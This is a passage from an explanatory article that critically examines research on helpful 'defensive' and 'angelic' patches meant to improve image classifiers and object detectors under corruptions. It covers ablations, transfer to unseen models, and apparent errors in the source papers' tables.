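One rival is an unadversarial patch that Wang and colleagues made with the same four source models. The other is a program that randomly resizes and pads each image before the classifier receives it, which its designers intended as a defence against adversarial examples. The averages over the four classifiers, in per cent, are:

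| Images | No defence | Unadversarial patch | Random resizing | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 52.0 | 55.9 | 50.7 | 84.4 |
| Laser beam | 82.3 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 97.0 |
| Adversarial patch | 41.0 | 32.5 | 49.7 | 61.0 |

The headline gains of 31.1 points on corruptions and 20.2 on the two attacks together are averages of the defensive patch's margins over the unadversarial patch and random resizing. Those margins are 28.5 and 33.7 points on corruptions, and 24.5 and 15.9 on attacks. Compared with no defence, the defensive patch gains 32.4 points on corruptions and 17.4 on attacks, so the headline figures slightly understate its benefit on corruptions and slightly overstate it on attacks.

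The gap is wider for MobileNet. Wang and colleagues report that their patch outperforms the unadversarial one on this network by "up to" 44.11%, which matches the average margin over the three kinds of noise. Compared with no defence, the average gain is about 23 points. Much of the 44-point margin comes from the unadversarial patch making MobileNet worse. It cut the network's accuracy from 49.71% to 36.38% on corrupted images and from 92.33% to 73.14% on clear ones.

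Wang and colleagues attribute the unadversarial patch's weaker result to their use of a plain average to combine the classifiers. An unadversarial patch made for VGG alone raised that classifier's accuracy on corruptions to 94.93%, but the version made for all four classifiers reached only 70.36%. Making one patch work for several classifiers is hard, and the defensive patch's extra stages appear to handle this well.

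### What each loss contributes

Wang and colleagues also made versions of the patch with one or more losses left out. They began with four source models and tested the effect of $L_p$, the loss from stage one. Their figures for the complete method match the ResNet results above, except that accuracy under adversarial patches is 68.81% here and 70.81% there. Set beside ResNet's no-patch baseline, the accuracies in per cent are:

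| Version | Corruptions | Laser beam | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 51.51 | 85.65 | 53.51 |
| $L_t$ only | 61.73 | 88.90 | 46.45 |
| $L_t$ and $L_p$ | 71.21 | 94.35 | 59.02 |
| All three losses | 76.04 | 96.04 | 68.81 |

The frame made with $L_t$ alone does about as well as the four-model unadversarial patch, which reached 62.55% on corruptions for ResNet. The frame shape therefore explains little of the advantage over unadversarial patches, at least on this classifier. When the adversarial patch is present, this frame does worse than no frame.

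Starting from the stage-one pattern adds 9.5 points on corruptions and 12.6 under adversarial patches. $L_c$ adds another 4.8 points on corruptions and about 10 under adversarial patches. Each addition improved the results in every column, which is fairly good evidence that both losses help ResNet.

Wang and colleagues intended $L_c$ to improve transfer. To test it, they made frames with ResNet as the only classifier in stage two and tried them on the other three. On corrupted images, those three classifiers averaged 29.2% accuracy with $L_t$, 35.9% with $L_t$ and $L_c$, and 47.7% with all three losses, which is still slightly worse than the 52.1% they averaged with no patch. With the laser beam, accuracy also rose as losses were added, from 52.9% to 57.7% and then to 70.1%. Under adversarial patches, $L_c$ made almost no difference.

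In this test, the stage-one pattern improved transfer more than $L_c$, the loss designed for that purpose, adding 11.8 points on corruptions compared with 6.7. The comparison isn't exact, because the effect of a loss can depend on what is already present, and Wang and colleagues did not test $L_t$ with $L_p$ alone here.

VGG-19 may explain part of the result. It supplied the gradients for stage one, so a frame listed as using only ResNet had two source models with different designs. A pattern that works on both is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Adding the stage-one pattern improved accuracy on corrupted images for VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, but improved it even more for MobileNet.

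The gain from $L_c$ is harder to explain when stage two has only one classifier. There is then only one intermediate patch, and $L_c$ is zero when the final frame is identical to it, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a different frame. Wang and colleagues suggest that the relations between distant parts of an image matter for robust recognition even within a single model. A simpler possibility is that the final frame moves only partway towards the intermediate patch in each round. It would then change more slowly and fit ResNet less closely, which could help on other classifiers regardless of what the Gram matrix contained.

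### Other shapes, and adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tested whether the patch has to be a square frame by making versions with circular, triangular and trapezoidal masks of about the same area. VGG's accuracy on clear images was 99.78% with the circle, 98.87% with the triangle and 99.93% with the trapezoid, compared with 99.27% for the original frame. They conclude that the patch's shape hardly matters.

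On clear images, VGG is right 92.67% of the time without a patch, and all four shapes bring it close to 100%, so there is little room for one shape to do better than another. Accuracy in fog or snow would be a more sensitive test of shape.

People who own the classifier can also retrain it. In adversarial training, each step first alters the training photographs to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. Wang and colleagues trained all four classifiers this way. Adding defensive patches to the objects raised these more robust classifiers' accuracy by a further 29.32 points under corruptions and 23.03 under adversarial noise.

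Those gains are close to the 32.4 and 17.4 points for ordinarily trained classifiers, so the patches remained useful after adversarial training. But adversarial training prepares a classifier for small worst-case changes, not for bad weather. A classifier trained on foggy and snowy photographs would be a harder test of how much a frame can add.

### Attention maps

In the first of two further analyses of why the patches work, Wang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's score for a class. For degraded images, the highlighted region covered more of the image with the frame than without it. They interpret this as evidence that the frame leads the classifier to use more global features, meaning information from across the whole picture.

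The maps show that the frame changed which parts of the image affected the answer, but they can't show that the classifier made better use of the object. The frame runs around the edge of the picture, so a classifier that took the label mostly from the frame would also have a wider heat map. Heat maps of this kind usually have much lower resolution than the image, which makes it hard to tell a thin border from the part of the object next to it.

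The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues selected images that the classifier got wrong without the frame and right with it. If the heat maps spread just as widely on images where the frame didn't help, the spread would not explain the successes.

### Distance from the decision boundary

The other analysis measures how hard it is to change the classifier's prediction. The decision boundary separates images that a classifier puts in one class from images that it puts in another. Computing an image's exact distance to this boundary is impractical for a large network, so Wang and colleagues followed a method that Liu and colleagues had used for their attack. An algorithm alters the image in small steps towards another class, and the number of steps before the prediction changes serves as the distance.

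Wang and colleagues applied this to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, with ResNet as the classifier. Their charts show that images with defensive patches generally needed more steps. For one class they examined separately, the distance to each of the nine other classes also increased.

This supports the explanation from the four-pixel example, that a helpful patch adds a margin that noise has to overcome. However, ResNet was a source model, and the steps follow the direction that most harms the classifier. Fog isn't optimised to harm the classifier, so the number of steps is only an indirect guide to performance in bad weather.

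A larger distance from the boundary also doesn't show whether the margin comes from the object or the patch. In the four-pixel model, a step of length 0.01 in the most damaging direction lowers the score by 0.015. Without the patch, the right object scores 0.05, and four steps are enough to make the classifier reject it. With the patch, it scores 0.75, and rejection takes 50 steps. But a blank object with the patch scores 0.5, so the classifier accepts it even though there is nothing to recognise, and reversing that mistake takes 34 steps.

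A mismatch test like Salman and colleagues' would show better than either analysis whether the margin comes from the object or the frame. The test would put the "ship" frame around a photograph of a cat. If the classifiers still usually predicted "cat", most of the 32-point gain on corruptions could reflect better recognition of the object. If they usually predicted "ship", the frame would be working mainly as a printed label.

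## How do angelic patches help an object detector?

Wang and colleagues designed their frame for classifiers, and it suits a road sign better than a pedestrian. Si and colleagues optimise their angelic patch for detectors and place it as a square in the centre of the object itself. Every person in the scene can wear a copy of the same pattern.

### Why detectors are harder to help than to attack

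A patch that works on a classifier may do nothing to a detector. *DPatch* (2018), which introduced an adversarial patch designed for detectors, tried a patch like Brown and colleagues' on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The detector still recognised every object in the scene. According to the paper, this is because Faster R-CNN finds regions that may contain objects before it labels them, so a sticker beside a banana doesn't decide the label of the banana's own region.

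Si and colleagues made patches for Faster R-CNN and for SSD. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then labels each region and corrects its edges. SSD computes boxes and labels in a single pass, without proposing regions first.

With either detector, a helpful patch has to get both the box and the label right, while an attacker has to spoil only one of them. Suppose that a detection counts if its confidence in the label is above 0.5 and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, and that in frost a detector finds 50 of 100 people. Of the 50 it misses, 20 have a good box but low confidence, 10 have high confidence but a bad box, and 20 have both problems. A patch that fixed only the confidence would recover 20 people, one that fixed only the boxes would recover 10, and the other 20 would need both fixes. An attacker could hide the 50 people the detector does find by lowering the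 confidence alone.

Scenes with several objects add to the difficulty. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors on degraded images, found them highly robust on images with only one object to detect, but only about 12% of COCO's photographs have just one. In a crowd, one person's patch can also cover part of another person's patch.

### Computing the patch

Si and colleagues make one patch for each category of object, so every person wears the same pattern and every bus wears a different one. They look for the patch $p_i$ for category $i$ that minimises the average detection loss:

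$$p_i = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,b,t,\delta}\left[J_{det}(A_{det}(p, x, b, t, \delta), b, i, f)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $b$ is the list of true boxes around the objects of category $i$, and $f$ is the detector. The operator $A_{det}$ scales the patch by a transformation $t$, pastes a copy into each box and then applies a corruption $\delta$ to the whole image. For SSD, the loss has the form

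$$J_{det} = J_{loc}(\hat{b}, b) + J_{conf}(\hat{c}, i)$$

where $J_{loc}$ is the part for the predicted boxes $\hat{b}$ and $J_{conf}$ is the part for the confidence scores $\hat{c}$. Faster R-CNN has a similar loss.

Si, Li and colleagues, in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance Supplementary Material*, give the sizes. For the category "person", the procedure is:

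1. Start with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels whose values are all zero.
2. Take a training photograph and the true box of each person in it.
3. For each box, scale the patch to half the length of the box's shorter side and paste it at the centre.
4. If the patch is to be corruption-aware, apply the corruption to the whole image.
5. Run the detector and compute the detection loss.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels and move each pixel by a fixed step against the sign of its gradient: $p \leftarrow p - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p J_{det})$.
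7. Repeat with the next photograph, going through the training set several times.

A person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high gets a 50-by-50-pixel patch, which covers one eighth of the box. On a square box the patch covers a quarter, which Si and colleagues set as the upper limit so that people could realistically wear or attach the pattern. They also zoom the patch in and out during training to imitate changes of viewpoint, but do not give the range of zoom.

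Small objects leave little room for a pattern. According to *Robust Onion*, about 42% of the objects in COCO are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch on one of them is at most 16 pixels wide. Si and colleagues removed boxes with sides under 12 pixels from the whole dataset, because shrinking the patch further is difficult. They argue that large boxes matter more in practice because those boxes usually belong to nearby objects.

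Because all the copies come from one patch, each pixel's gradient is the sum of its effects everywhere it appears. If brightening one patch pixel would raise the loss by 0.4 per unit through the first person's copy, and lower it by 0.1 and 0.2 through two others, the sum is +0.1, so the algorithm darkens the pixel. That step makes the first person easier to detect and the other two harder. After training on many photographs, the pattern is a compromise between all the people in them.

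When two copies of the patch overlap, the software draws one on top of the other. The hidden part of the lower copy doesn't affect the image, so its gradient is zero and only the visible part contributes to the update.

In the digital tests, only another patch can hide a patch. The software pastes each patch at the centre of the box whatever is there, so if a bicycle is in front of a pedestrian's chest, the patch lies on top of the bicycle, whereas a real raincoat would be behind it.

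### Patches made with and without frost

Si and colleagues trained their corruption-aware patches on images with simulated frost and their corruption-agnostic patches on clear images. One figure caption instead says the agnostic loss was computed on corrupted images without a patch. That can't be right, because a loss that doesn't depend on the patch gives no gradient for changing it.

The frost comes from ImageNet-C, at the third of five severities. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the ImageNet-C corruptions to images of any size and used them to build COCO-C, the usual benchmark for detectors. They warn against training on these corruptions, because the benchmark measures how well a model performs on degradations it was not trained on. The agnostic results fit that purpose, while the aware results measure only how much a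 patch can help when its maker knows exactly what kind of degradation to expect.

Severity 3 also alters images by different amounts depending on the corruption. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much 19 corruptions changed the pixels of COCO images. At severity 3, frost changed them most. Its score of 9.7 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the full brightness scale, compared with about 5% for JPEG compression at the same severity. On another of their measures, which uses a neural network to compare images, noise and most kinds of blur were stronger than frost. Frost is therefore a demanding test on at least one measure, but it is only one corruption at one strength.

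### Results under simulated frost

Si and colleagues tested seven categories of object that would be easy to find for later tests with printed patches: bus, cup, person, bottle, bowl, laptop and chair. The table gives percentages averaged over all seven, first without a patch and then with one. Average precision is COCO's main measure, and average recall allows up to 100 boxes per image. The SSD row averages the supplement's results for the seven categories.

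| Detector and patch | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, aware | 14.0 → 22.0 | 27.0 → 41.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, agnostic | 14.3 → 17.8 | 26.6 → 37.9 |
| SSD, aware | 14.6 → 18.4 | 31.5 → 39.2 |

The gains are measured against having no patch, so they already account for whatever part of the object the patch hides. The agnostic patch, whose maker doesn't know about the frost, still provides most of the aware patch's gain in recall (11.3 points compared with 14.1), but less than half of its gain in precision (3.5 points compared with 8.0).

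This may be because the two measures use confidence differently. A correct box counts towards recall even if its confidence is low, as long as it is among the 100 that COCO allows. Average precision falls when wrong boxes have higher confidence than correct ones. With the agnostic patch, the detector seems to produce many more correct boxes without reliably giving them higher confidence than the wrong ones.

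The gains vary widely between categories. With aware patches, Faster R-CNN's average precision rose from 9.8 to 25.3 on laptops and doubled from 10.4 to 21.1 on bottles, but rose only from 12.8 to 13.8 on cups. On people, the category that motivates the work, it rose from 33.4 to 39.5, less than the average gain. With agnostic patches, chairs and people accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain, and precision on buses was practically unchanged at 19.7 and 19.8.

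The aware patch helped Faster R-CNN most on large objects, where precision rose from 26.8 to 35.9. On small objects, precision rose from 0.6 to 2.2, so the detector had almost no success with them even when they carried patches.

SSD's results on large objects were mixed. Its precision on large buses fell from 59.2 to 55.8, although recall rose from 53.1 to 64.0, and the same happened with large laptops. With the patch, SSD drew more correct boxes, but apparently also more wrong ones, or wrong ones with higher confidence.

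Si and colleagues interpret the rise in average precision as fewer false detections and better-placed boxes. Average precision also rises when a detector finds more objects, so the rise alone can't establish either claim. Their training curves are more direct evidence. For the category "person", the localisation and classification losses with the patch both fell below their values on the same images without it, so the patch improved both parts of the task, at least on its training images. A breakdown of the test errors by type would show how much each part contributed to the rise in average precision. *Differences in Detection* (2026) used such a breakdown, called TIDE, to compare a detector's errors on clean and noisy COCO images.

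Si and colleagues also give a simpler measure, the share of objects that the detector finds with confidence above 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5. The aware patches raised this share in every category, on both frosted and clear images, and made it two to three times as high in some categories. The gains were largest where the degradation had harmed detection most.

Michaelis and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on clean COCO images and an average of 18.2 across 15 corruptions at all severities. Their figures cover all of COCO's categories, so the comparison with 22.0 is rough, but it suggests that the aware patch recovers only part of the performance lost to frost.

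Switching to a newer detector can bring a similar gain. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports an average precision of 17.5 for Faster R-CNN and 25.5 for the newer YOLOv8s on corrupted COCO images, and this 8-point difference equals the gain from the aware patch. Newer detectors still have room to improve. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows that three later YOLO models and RT-DETR, which has a different design, all lose precision steadily as corruption becomes more severe. But Si and colleagues made their patches for detectors from 2015 and 2016, and a patch may add less to a detector that makes fewer errors.

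### Repeated rows in the category tables

Some results in Si and colleagues' table of agnostic patches for Faster R-CNN can't be right, because the rows for cups in fog, low contrast and changed brightness are nearly identical to the rows for people. The numbers probably belong to people, since the detector's precision on cups is far lower in the table of aware patches. Neither set is reliable, because the tables don't show which rows are correct.

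The frost rows for cups are also suspect. All 24 figures have the same digit after the decimal point as the corresponding figures for people, and nine are identical. Independent measurements would not agree like this by chance. The average that rises from 14.3 to 17.8 includes these rows, but leaving cups out hardly changes it (14.0 to 17.8).

The SSD table has a similar fault. For buses, the frost rows are identical to the brightness rows. For people, the rows without a patch are identical, and so are the precision figures with one. The shared numbers here are probably for brightness, because SSD's precision without a patch is 43.8 on buses and 41.1 on people, well above the 34.5 and 28.3 listed for frost in the table of aware patches. Across the other five categories, average precision under frost is 6.6 without an agnostic patch and 7.8 with one. Average recall rises much more, from 24.2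 to 37.0.

In several rows, precision is higher at an IoU threshold of 0.75 than at 0.5. For example, Faster R-CNN scores 22.3 at 0.75 and 20.8 at 0.5 on frosted bottles without a patch. This should never happen, because any box that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. The columns for single thresholds are therefore doubtful, and so to some extent is the main figure, which averages over thresholds.

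The baselines also differ between tables. Faster R-CNN's precision on frosted people without a patch is 33.4 in the aware table and 26.2 in the agnostic one. Simulated frost is random, so some variation is normal, but this difference is about as large as the patch's effect. This makes comparisons between aware and agnostic patches within a single category unreliable. The seven-category baselines are much closer, at 14.0 and 14.3.

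### Other corruptions, tilted images and partly patched scenes

Si and colleagues tested the agnostic patches under 15 corruptions, including fog and changes in brightness and contrast. Their charts show improvements for both detectors under most of them. In fog, according to the supplement, Faster R-CNN's average precision rose from 29.8 to 38.6 on buses, from 20.1 to 31.2 on laptops and from 6.5 to 15.2 on chairs. It fell from 24.4 to 20.1 on bottles, but rose at both single thresholds reported in the same rows, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

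These improvements make it unlikely that the patches work only against frost. They also support the margin explanation from the four-pixel example more strongly than the aware results do, because Si and colleagues optimised these patches on clear images.

Si and colleagues also tested the patches under random affine transformations, which rotate, stretch, shift or slant the whole image together with its patches. Although training had not included such transformations, the patches still helped both detectors, and by more than on untransformed images. This fits their finding that patches help most where the detector does worst without them.

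Scores on transformed images depend on whether the annotated boxes move with the objects. Becker and colleagues note that the elastic transform corruption warps the image but leaves the boxes where they were, so a correct detection can count as an error. Si and colleagues don't say how they handled the boxes in their affine test. If the boxes didn't match the objects, scores would be lower both with and without patches, and the size of the gain could be misleading.

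Recall also improved in scenes where only some of the objects had patches, as would happen in a street where a few pedestrians wear the raincoat. The results don't separate the objects with patches from those without, however, so the patched objects could account for the whole gain, and we can't tell whether the detector got better or worse at finding the objects without patches.

### What the patch's size and position reveal

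To paste a patch, the software needs the object's true bounding box, which is what the detector is supposed to find. The patch is always half as wide as the box's shorter side and lies at the box's centre. Si and colleagues chose this scaling "to implicitly gain spatial information".

If a person's true box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch is 40 pixels wide. Anyone who knew the rule could ignore the person, double the patch's width to get 80 pixels, and centre a box on the patch. They would still have to guess the height, but with the right width and centre, any height between 100 and 400 pixels gives an IoU of at least 0.5.

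The algorithm chooses the pattern using thousands of boxes that are about twice as wide as the pattern, and part of the loss measures errors in the box. A pattern that makes the detector draw a box of that width therefore lowers the loss on almost every photograph. The optimisation can find such a pattern without making the object any easier to recognise, even though nobody gave the detector this rule and its weights don't change.

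A patch could even produce a detection with no object behind it. *APRICOT* (2019) shows that printed patterns can do this, with more than 1,000 photographs of patches designed to trigger false detections of ten kinds of object. Si and colleagues' scoring would count a box drawn tightly around an angelic patch as an error, because the patch covers at most a quarter of the true box and the IoU would be 0.25 or less. But a box twice as wide could count as a success, whether or not the detector had used the object.

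A printed patch gives a less exact indication of the bounding box than a digital one. Someone who stretches out their arms can triple the width of their box. In the digital test the patch would grow with the box, up to a limit set by the person's height, but a pattern printed on a raincoat stays the same size. The digital gains may therefore overstate what the same pattern does on clothing. Si and colleagues did film real objects with printed patches, which avoids this problem.

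A patch placed at a random position inside the object's true bounding box still improved recall. The benefit therefore does not depend on the patch marking the exact centre, and a slightly misplaced sticker should still be useful. This test only partly explains how the patches help.

However, the patch still lay inside the true box, and Si and colleagues mention no change in its size. Suppose the object is square and the patch can lie anywhere in the true box. In about 85% of positions, a box of the right size centred on the patch would have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, the threshold used in this test. A detector that relied entirely on the patch could therefore still do well.

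Si and colleagues compare their patches only with no patch. A plain square of the same size, in the same place, would help to separate the two explanations, because it would hide as much of the object and indicate the box just as well but lack the optimised pattern. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide to testing software for vision models, warns that a patch can affect a detector simply by covering the object.

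Such a control would probably show that an arbitrary square on the body does not help by itself, because Thys and colleagues' detector found fewer people when patches of random noise covered part of each person. Si and colleagues' gains therefore probably depend on the optimised pattern. It is unclear whether that pattern strengthens the detector's response to the object or acts as a marker from which the detector gets the box.

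Changing the patch's size independently of the box would test this better. If the pattern acts as a size marker, halving the patch's size should shrink the predicted boxes even though the objects stay the same. If the detector uses the object itself to place the box's edges, the boxes should stay roughly where they are.

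## Do the patches help models they were not made for?

The gains that Si and colleagues measured under simulated frost came from Faster R-CNN and SSD, each tested with patches made from its own gradients. A pedestrian in a patterned raincoat doesn't know which detector the next car uses, so the pattern has to work on models it was not made for, and the wearer can't check beforehand whether it does.

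The useful comparison is with each unseen model's own no-patch baseline, because an average over many models can hide a drop in one of them. Suppose that five makes of car each detect 50% of pedestrians in fog, and that a patterned raincoat raises the rate to 65% for four makes but lowers it to 40% for the fifth. The average rises by 10 points, but the wearer would be safer in an ordinary coat in front of the fifth make.

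### Defensive patches made with one classifier

Wang and colleagues made frames using one classifier at a time in stage two and tested them on the other three. Four source classifiers, three unseen classifiers for each and four kinds of image give 48 results. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the source classifiers' accuracy with their own frames.

| Images | No patch | Unadversarial patch, unseen models | Defensive patch, unseen models | Defensive patch, source model |
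|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 93.3 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 100.0 |
| Corruptions | 52.0 | 37.0 | 43.9 | 94.0 |
| Laser beam | 82.3 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial patch | 41.0 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 87.6 |

In 46 of the 48 results, the unseen classifier did worse with the frame than with no patch. For example, the frames made with VGG cut ResNet's accuracy from 94.65% to 84.03% on clear images and from 51.51% to 39.08% on corrupted ones. On clear images, the frames raised the average error rate of unseen classifiers from 6.7% to 22.8%.

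The two exceptions are small. Frames made with ResNet raised ShuffleNet's accuracy on corrupted images from 49.71% to 52.33%, but the paper also gives ShuffleNet's baseline as 52.04%, which would reduce the gain to 0.29 percentage points. In a separate test of what seems to be the same combination, ShuffleNet reached only 50.35%. Frames made with ShuffleNet raised VGG's accuracy under adversarial patches from 19.99% to 21.28%.

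Wang and colleagues claim that their patches transfer better than unadversarial ones, which is true in 46 of the 48 comparisons. But the unadversarial patches lowered accuracy in all 48, so a patch can outperform them and still lower accuracy. As an example, Wang and colleagues cite an average advantage of 10.51 points on corrupted images for patches made with ResNet. That average includes ResNet itself, and the advantage is 10.0 points on the three classifiers not used to make the patches.

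Similarity to the source model did not prevent a drop in accuracy either. VGG-19 supplied the starting pattern for every frame, but the closely related VGG-16 lost the most accuracy on clear images, falling from 92.67% to between 62% and 72% with frames made for the other three classifiers. ResNet and ShuffleNet performed best with each other's frames. Salman and colleagues had more success within one model family. Their textures optimised on ResNet-50 mostly helped ResNet-18 in the simulator, but all the gradients for those textures came from ResNet-50.

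### Why a patch for one model can harm another

Adding a second classifier to the four-pixel example shows how this happens. The first classifier, A, multiplies the two patch pixels by 0.8 and −0.6, so its best patch is (0.5, −0.5), a white pixel beside a black one. Classifier B multiplies the object pixels by the same numbers as A, but the patch pixels by 0.2 and 0.5. Without a patch, both give the object a score of 0.05 and accept it.

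A's patch raises A's score by 0.7. For B, the white pixel adds 0.1 and the black one subtracts 0.25, so the score falls from 0.05 to −0.10 and B rejects an object it would have recognised without the patch. The two classifiers agree about every object on a mid-grey background and differ only in how they respond to the patch area, which held nothing informative before the patch was added.

Real classifiers can differ in this way much more. Training determines how a network responds to ordinary photographs, but an optimised pattern looks like nothing in the training set, so two networks with similar accuracy may respond to it differently. If a frame optimised for "ship" looks slightly more like "truck" to an unseen classifier, it will push photographs of ships towards the wrong label.

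### Adding source models

A patch-maker who can't get the unseen model's gradients can use several substitutes at once. The usual method is to minimise the average loss over $N$ source models:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(f_i(A(p, x)), y)\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is one of the source models, and $A$ pastes patch $p$ into photograph $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The reasoning is the same as for expectation over transformation, but with different models instead of different views. A pattern that depends on something all the networks have learned lowers every term of the sum, while one that depends on a peculiarity of one network lowers only that network's term. The first kind of pattern is also more likely to work on a network outside the set.

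Averaging the loss over several source models doesn't guarantee that a patch will help every model, even the source models. Wang and colleagues' averaged unadversarial patch harmed MobileNet, one of its four source models. The average loss can fall while the loss on one model rises, if it drops steeply enough on the other three.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of source models for their own patch from one to four. They report that accuracy rose as they added models, including on unseen models. The paper's main text does not name the unseen models in this test or give their accuracies. With four source models, all four of the paper's classifiers are in use, so testing on an unseen model would require a fifth.

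"Better" may also mean only better than with fewer source models. With one source model, unseen classifiers average 43.9% accuracy on corrupted images, about 8 points lower than with no patch, and a modest improvement would not close that gap. A more direct test would make the frame with three of the classifiers, try it on the fourth, and compare the result with the fourth's accuracy without a patch, repeating this with each classifier left out in turn.

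Adding source models makes the frame less effective for the models already in the set. On corrupted images, the classifiers average 94.0% accuracy when each has a frame made for it alone, but 84.4% with a frame made for all four. Under adversarial patches, the average falls from 87.6% to 61.0%. This suggests that there is a limit to how well a single pattern can work for different networks.

### Angelic patches made with one detector

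Si and colleagues first tried patches made with one detector, Faster R-CNN or SSD, on the other. Each detector's patches helped the other on only some object categories. In the supplement, they conclude that these patches do not transfer between the two detectors.

According to the supplement, patches made for Faster R-CNN alone also raised recall on corrupted images for three other detectors, FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5. The gains were consistent but small, and patches made for SSD alone transferred far less well. The results are in charts without stated values, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

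This pattern may depend more on the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts visual features from the image. Overall design doesn't explain it, because FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5 are all single-pass detectors, like SSD and unlike Faster R-CNN. In torchvision, the software library that supplied some of Si and colleagues' detectors, the standard versions of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet all use a ResNet-50 backbone, while the standard SSD uses VGG-16. If the test used those versions, the patches were not made for FCOS or RetinaNet, but both have the same type of backbone as Faster R-CNN, a source model. YOLOv5 has a different backbone, so it is the strongest test of the three.

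### Alternating between two detectors

Si and colleagues then made patches using both detectors. They did not average the two losses. The algorithm updates a single patch using one detector's gradient and then the other's:

$$p \leftarrow p - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p J_{FRCNN})$$

$$p \leftarrow p - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p J_{SSD})$$

$J_{FRCNN}$ and $J_{SSD}$ are the detection losses of Faster R-CNN and SSD. Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so a step for either detector changes a pixel's value by the same amount, $\epsilon$. If one detector's gradient at a pixel is 0.9 and the other's is −0.1, their average is 0.4, and the larger gradient would set the direction of the change. With alternating sign updates, the two steps cancel and the pixel's value stays the same. A pixel's value changes steadily only when the same direction of change helps both detectors.

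Classifiers A and B show the effect on a small scale. Starting from mid-grey with steps of 0.1, A moves the patch to (0.1, −0.1). B also benefits from a brighter first pixel, but it needs a brighter second pixel where A needs a darker one, so its step takes the patch to (0.2, 0). After six steps, the first pixel has reached white and the second is back at mid-grey. Adding a third classifier, C, which multiplies the patch pixels by 0.4 and 0.6 and supplies no gradients, gives these scores for the right object:

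| Classifier | No patch | Patch made with A | Patch made with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| C (unseen) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The patch made with A alone makes C reject the object, while the joint patch helps all three. A gains less from the joint patch than from its own, much as the four classifiers gained less from the shared defensive frame. The joint patch helps C because C, like A and B, gives a higher score when the first pixel is bright. A classifier with a negative weight on that pixel would do worse with the joint patch than with no patch, however well A and B agreed.

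In Si and colleagues' tests, the patches made with both detectors improved detection on both. They also improved it on FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, for every category tested. Si and colleagues measured recall and precision for detections with confidence above 0.5. They call the improvements "drastic" but again present them only in charts.

This is much better evidence for the pedestrian case than the defensive-patch results, because it compares unseen models with and without a patch and finds a gain. But it covers only one pair of source detectors and three unseen ones, and all five have versions trained on the COCO dataset. Shared training photographs may make transfer easier, but they can't be enough on their own, since the four classifiers in Wang and colleagues' tests also shared a dataset. A carmaker's own detector would probably have learned from different photographs with different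 labels.

The form of the output may also explain why Faster R-CNN's patches gave unseen detectors a small benefit, whereas single-classifier frames usually did harm. A classifier has to give one label for the whole image, so a frame that looks like a truck competes with the ship inside it. A detector can draw a false box around a patch and still keep the correct box around the person. Counting the false boxes that unseen detectors draw around the patches would test this explanation.

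### Does help transfer less readily than harm?

Si and colleagues argue that helpful patches should transfer less well than attacks, because a helpful patch has to improve both the label and the box, while an attack only has to spoil one of them. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of affecting the label as intended on an unseen detector and, independently, a 60% chance of affecting the box as intended. An attack then works 84% of the time, and a helpful patch fully works 36% of the time. In practice the two effects are unlikely to be independent, since both depend on many of the same features, and that would narrow the gap.

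Adversarial patches, which are meant to make detectors fail, don't transfer easily between models either. Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches "do not transfer well" to very different designs such as Faster R-CNN, and that optimising for several designs at once might help. Si and colleagues cite them as making a stronger claim, that it was impossible for wearable adversarial patches to transfer between detectors. Si and colleagues' alternating update is a version of the suggestion to optimise for several designs, used to make patches that help detectors.

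Thys and colleagues also found a reason some patches depend on the source model's list of classes. When they optimised a patch to lower YOLOv2's score for "person", the detector tended to assign the pattern to another class, and one patch came to resemble a teddy bear. They note that such a patch transfers less well to models whose training data has no teddy bears. A helpful patch for "person" avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because any car's detector needs a class for people. But COCO has a single class for people, and if a detector separates pedestrians from cyclists, the pattern could favour one over the other.

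Whether a patch helps or harms also depends on what counts as a detection. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual measures exaggerate the danger of adversarial patches. If a patch makes a detector draw a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian, the intersection over union (IoU) with the true box may drop below 0.5, and the attack counts as a success even though a car would still brake for the smaller box. Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps that person at all.

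Under this rule, an attacker can't succeed just by making the box inaccurate. In a pilot experiment, Cao and colleagues optimised a patch only to shift the boxes away from people. The IoU fell no further than about 0.6, and the attack failed on every image because the confidence scores stayed high. They had to lower both the overlap and the confidence. A helper would only need to produce a confident box that touches the pedestrian. If the aim is to make a car brake, much of the advantage that Si and colleagues attribute to attackers may disappear.

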